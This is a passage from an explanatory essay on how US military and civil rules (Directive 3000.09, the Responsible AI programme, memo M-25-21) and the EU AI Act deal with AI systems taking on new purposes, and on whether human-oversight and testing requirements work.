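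President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the 2023 text within 90 days and review it annually afterwards, so its details may since have changed. The order came in a national security memorandum (NSPM-11). Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, objected to the hurry and asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited operators' use of their own judgement (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop reports that Gallego also warned of friendly fire, and of enemies triggering accidents with hastily fielded weapons so that allies would withdraw access to their bases.

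A yearly review could help the directive keep up with the technology, but it could also weaken the safeguards a little each year. NSPM-11 also ordered a separate policy on AI in national security systems, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). That policy could fill much of the gap around decision-support software if it required a new review whenever the software took on a new function. But Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, note that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than external regulators, accountable for AI. The people who check a system would often also be under pressure to use it.

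NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes provisions in the annual defence bill that would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law. This would make those rules harder to set aside, because the January 2026 AI strategy created a board that can waive testing requirements unless they are in statute. The Pentagon would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress.

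### Responsible AI in the Pentagon

The Pentagon's "Responsible AI" programme sets the main limits on software outside the directive. It rests on five principles adopted in 2020. Under one of them, reliability, each AI capability should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses for as long as it is in service. A use that nobody has defined or tested would breach this principle, whether or not the software is a weapon.

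Applying a principle takes staff, however. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit of the programme. It explains that a central office, headed by the chief digital and AI officer, issues guidance, which the armed services and defence agencies carry out. Officials said that the department had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026. At that point the central office had filled three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

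That is 126 use cases for each of the three people working in the office. Their role was to advise on cases rather than examine every one themselves, but they would still have only about two working days a year for each, assuming 250 working days and no other duties. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the audit, reports that the office told GAO it was unlikely to fill its vacancies during a restructuring. In August 2025 the department had also moved the office down a level, so it no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary.

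Responsibility was unclear too. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter defining its members' roles or how often it should meet. Officials from four parts of the department said they had run into problems during that period that the council could have helped with. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for the programme, 29 were incomplete in April 2026.

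GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Nine had set up oversight bodies or taken steps towards them. But four reported that no requirements for their AI use matched the programme's basic tenets, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. The Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency, and the Marine Corps said the programme's tools were not available on classified systems. The survey is too small to represent all 378 uses, but it shows that an oversight body can exist even when nobody has set requirements for the system it oversees.

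A count of use cases can also hide a change of purpose. GAO describes Maven as a project that detects objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. That description covers Maven's imagery work but not the Maven Smart System's role in planning strikes. If an official register kept the same description, it would still list Maven as one use case, and readers could not tell from the register that Maven's function had changed.

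### The January 2026 strategy and independent testing

The AI strategy of 9 January 2026 was one of three memoranda setting out what Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) calls a "wartime-speed" agenda. GAO reports that the strategy "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models free from usage-policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications. This is a large change, because a programme that required well-defined uses now also requires removing some of the limits that suppliers put on use.

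The two requirements can be compatible. The Pentagon could reject Anthropic's limits and write its own, based on its own tests. Elected officials would then be responsible for the limits, which was the government's main argument in the dispute. But the department would need enough testers to find out what each model can do reliably, and it had too few. GAO reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon's independent test office oversaw only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes.

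Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons whether or not that office oversees them. For the other fast-track programmes, though, the organisation that wants the system may also judge the tests. Even if its testers are competent, they have less freedom to report that a system is unsuitable than testers who answer to someone else.

The way agencies buy AI can weaken a stated purpose before testing begins. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four federal departments and agencies, including Defense. In some cases, a company had introduced a capability before the agency had a specific requirement for AI. An agency that buys a product before looking for uses has no original requirement to compare those uses with.

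### Civil agencies and "significant modification"

The main rules for US civil agencies are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster but to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. Uses presumed to be high-impact include fraud detection in benefits and the identification of criminal suspects.

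An agency must test high-impact AI before using it and complete an impact assessment that states the intended purpose, the expected benefit and whether the data is suitable. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. Affected people should be able to get a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. The agency must stop using AI that does not meet the requirements.

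A system stays in the high-impact category even if it has a human reviewer. This avoids the main weakness of Directive 3000.09, which does not require senior approval when a human selects the target. But an agency could still try to avoid the category by arguing that its officers treat an output as just one piece of evidence, not as the "principal basis" for a decision. Checking that claim would require looking at how officers used the output in actual cases.

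The memorandum also defines a "significant modification" as an update to a system, or to the context of its use, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documents misleading. This includes a significant change of scope or purpose. The detector whose share of correct flags fell from 83% to 48% in a new population would qualify, although nobody had changed its code. Mobile Fortify's use on the street of a matching service built for border crossings would very probably qualify too.

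The definition is stronger than the duties attached to it. An impact assessment must include procedures for reassessing a system after a significant modification, but the agency writes those procedures and decides which modifications are significant. If an agency adds 5% more people to a watchlist every month, no single increase looks significant, but after two years the list is more than three times as long. A fixed trigger, such as a new review whenever the number of people screened doubles, would be harder to miss.

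The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from its rules on high-impact AI. It also exempts pilot programs from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI, so the memorandum would not cover a system like Robodebt in the United States.

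An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must give written reasons, report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days, certify every year that it is still valid and normally publish a summary. These conditions are much better than those on waivers of the weapons directive. However, the officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency and so has a reason to grant waivers generously.

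### What the public inventories show

Most federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, which gives journalists and affected people a chance to compare a system's stated purpose with what it does. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt, so the public cannot look up the 378 military uses in the same way.

The inventories have had gaps. An earlier GAO audit recommended that 15 agencies add required information or bring their data into line with official guidance. When auditors later looked for AI purchases to examine, officials at one agency suggested a recent use that was not in its public inventory. The Dutch public register had much larger gaps. Even a complete list would reveal function creep only if it were updated regularly and its old entries stayed visible, because replacing an old description with a new one hides the change.

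Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact AI met the minimum practices. Ten days later, GAO reported that Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the government's main purchasing agency were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Officials said their policies did not require it. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to change this. The audit suggests that one agency could repeat another's mistake because nobody had recorded it. It covered only purchasing, so it does not show how many high-impact systems met the deadline.

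### How the EU AI Act deals with a new purpose

The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as stated in the instructions, technical documents, advertising and sales material. A company therefore cannot easily describe a narrow use in the manual while promoting a much wider one to buyers. Most of the Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess whether people qualify for public benefits.

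Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk legally becomes its provider. Suppose a city buys a general-purpose language model to draft letters and then uses it to rank welfare applicants by their risk of fraud. The city would take on the duties of a company selling such a tool, including risk management, technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The supplier's testing of the model for drafting letters would not relieve the city of these duties.

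The original provider must normally give the new provider information and technical access, but it does not have to hand over documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This gives suppliers a reason to state limits on use. Anthropic's limits, however, led the Pentagon to exclude the company.

The clause works well when a system is given a new purpose, but less well when the purpose stays the same and the scale changes. A police force that expands an approved system from one railway station to a hundred might not become a provider. Another part of the Act helps by requiring public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems will affect fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how long and how often the body will use the system and which groups it is likely to affect. The body must update the assessment when those details change, but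 it decides for itself whether they have.

Most checking is internal. For many high-risk systems, the provider assesses its own compliance, and national authorities supervise afterwards. An authority can allow a system to be used before that assessment is complete for exceptional reasons such as public security. In urgent cases, the police can start using the system without permission, provided they request it without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results, though discarding a false match would not undo an arrest based on it.

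### Military exclusion and civilian reuse

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. The reasons given in its preamble include that the EU treaties leave national security to member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. Under this exclusion, a European army could build a system like Lavender without meeting any of the Act's requirements on data, logging or human oversight.

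A military AI system comes under the EU AI Act when someone uses it for another purpose, even temporarily. If an army lends its drone-tracking software to the police to follow people at a demonstration, the Act covers that use, and the police must make sure the software complies. A company that sells one product for both military and civilian use must also meet the Act's requirements, although the army need not follow them when it uses the product for defence.

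The EU AI Act covers military systems that are put to civilian use, but it stops covering a civilian system when an army adapts it for targeting, which is when its mistakes become most dangerous. The boundary around national security is harder to draw, because a government might use the same face-recognition cameras to look for thieves, terrorists and spies. Looking for thieves is law enforcement, which the Act covers, but officials could argue that looking for spies is national security, which it does not cover. A system used for both should come under the Act, but outsiders may have no way to find out about the mixed use.

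Like the American memorandum, the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would not have covered Robodebt either. The Dutch childcare benefits model, which learned from past cases, would probably have counted as high-risk.

These provisions are not yet fully in force. The duties for high-risk uses such as benefits and policing were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. The delay also lets agencies build systems into their routines before the duties apply.

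### Can a human-oversight rule make things worse?

All three sets of rules require some form of human control. The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that such requirements can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies and found two main problems.

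The evidence suggests that people cannot oversee algorithms in the way that policies expect. They often fail to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and they may override it when it is right. A promise of human oversight also makes a flawed tool look acceptable. An agency can adopt software that it would never trust to decide alone, then blame the official who failed to correct it, while the supplier can say that its product only gave advice.

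Directive 3000.09 strongly supports this argument, because a weapon can avoid the highest level of review if a person selects the target. Lavender also supports it, because the Israeli military could say that an analyst checked every target, even though the checks reportedly took 20 seconds. In both cases, a person's involvement was a reason to scrutinize the software less.

Human reviewers do sometimes catch errors. Officers at a Patriot battery in 2003 waited to look at flight data and spared an American jet, and soldiers using Maven switched off algorithms that had become less accurate. Both groups had information beyond the machine's output and enough time to use it. Experiments on automation bias also give mixed results, so they do not show that review never works. Removing the requirement for human review would not stop agencies from buying bad tools, and it could leave a wrongly accused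 person with nobody to appeal to.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of human oversight works, with public review and approval before adoption. He does not propose removing people from decisions. An agency could get some of that evidence at little expense by planting known errors among real cases. Suppose it plants 100 errors and its reviewers find 20. If they caught the same share of the detector's errors in its new population, they would clear 1,980 of the 9,900 people it wrongly flagged and miss the other 7,920, too many for human review to be an adequate safeguard.

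Public approval is harder to apply to the military, where a full description of a targeting system could help an enemy avoid it. Members of Congress with access to classified information could take on part of the approval role. They would need test results for the human reviewers as well as the software, but the rules examined here do not clearly require an agency to measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes.

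### Do strict rules slow useful systems?

The strongest case against more review comes from wars in which both sides adapt quickly. Suppose an enemy finds a new way to confuse a drone's cameras every month, and a senior review takes three months. If every correction needed a review, soldiers would always have software at least two versions behind. Delays and bad updates can both kill people, but investigators are much more likely to trace a death to a bad update.

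Civil agencies also face many rules, with GAO counting 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten oversight and advisory groups as of July 2025. A small office that wants software to sort its mail could spend more time on compliance than the software saves. Delay also harms the public if a better system would have paid benefits sooner or found more people entitled to them. Vought's memorandum responds by making precautions proportionate to risk and letting agencies streamline approvals for closely related uses.

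The public evidence that review delays autonomous weapons is weak. If no weapon had needed the senior review by 2019, the review had not delayed any by then, though it may have discouraged some designs. A software correction within the approved scope needs appropriate testing but not senior approval, and the directive requires developers to confirm that they can reprogram a weapon's algorithms quickly. The three-month problem arises only if a change takes the weapon outside that scope, which is when a review is most useful.

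Clear rules can also speed up adoption. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision gave commanders and project managers a "green light", because they now knew what they had to do to get approval. The Pentagon made a similar argument for Responsible AI in 2022, presenting trust as a way to overcome hesitation and speed adoption. Maven's early history supports this, since operators in Somalia disconnected its first algorithms after finding them useless.
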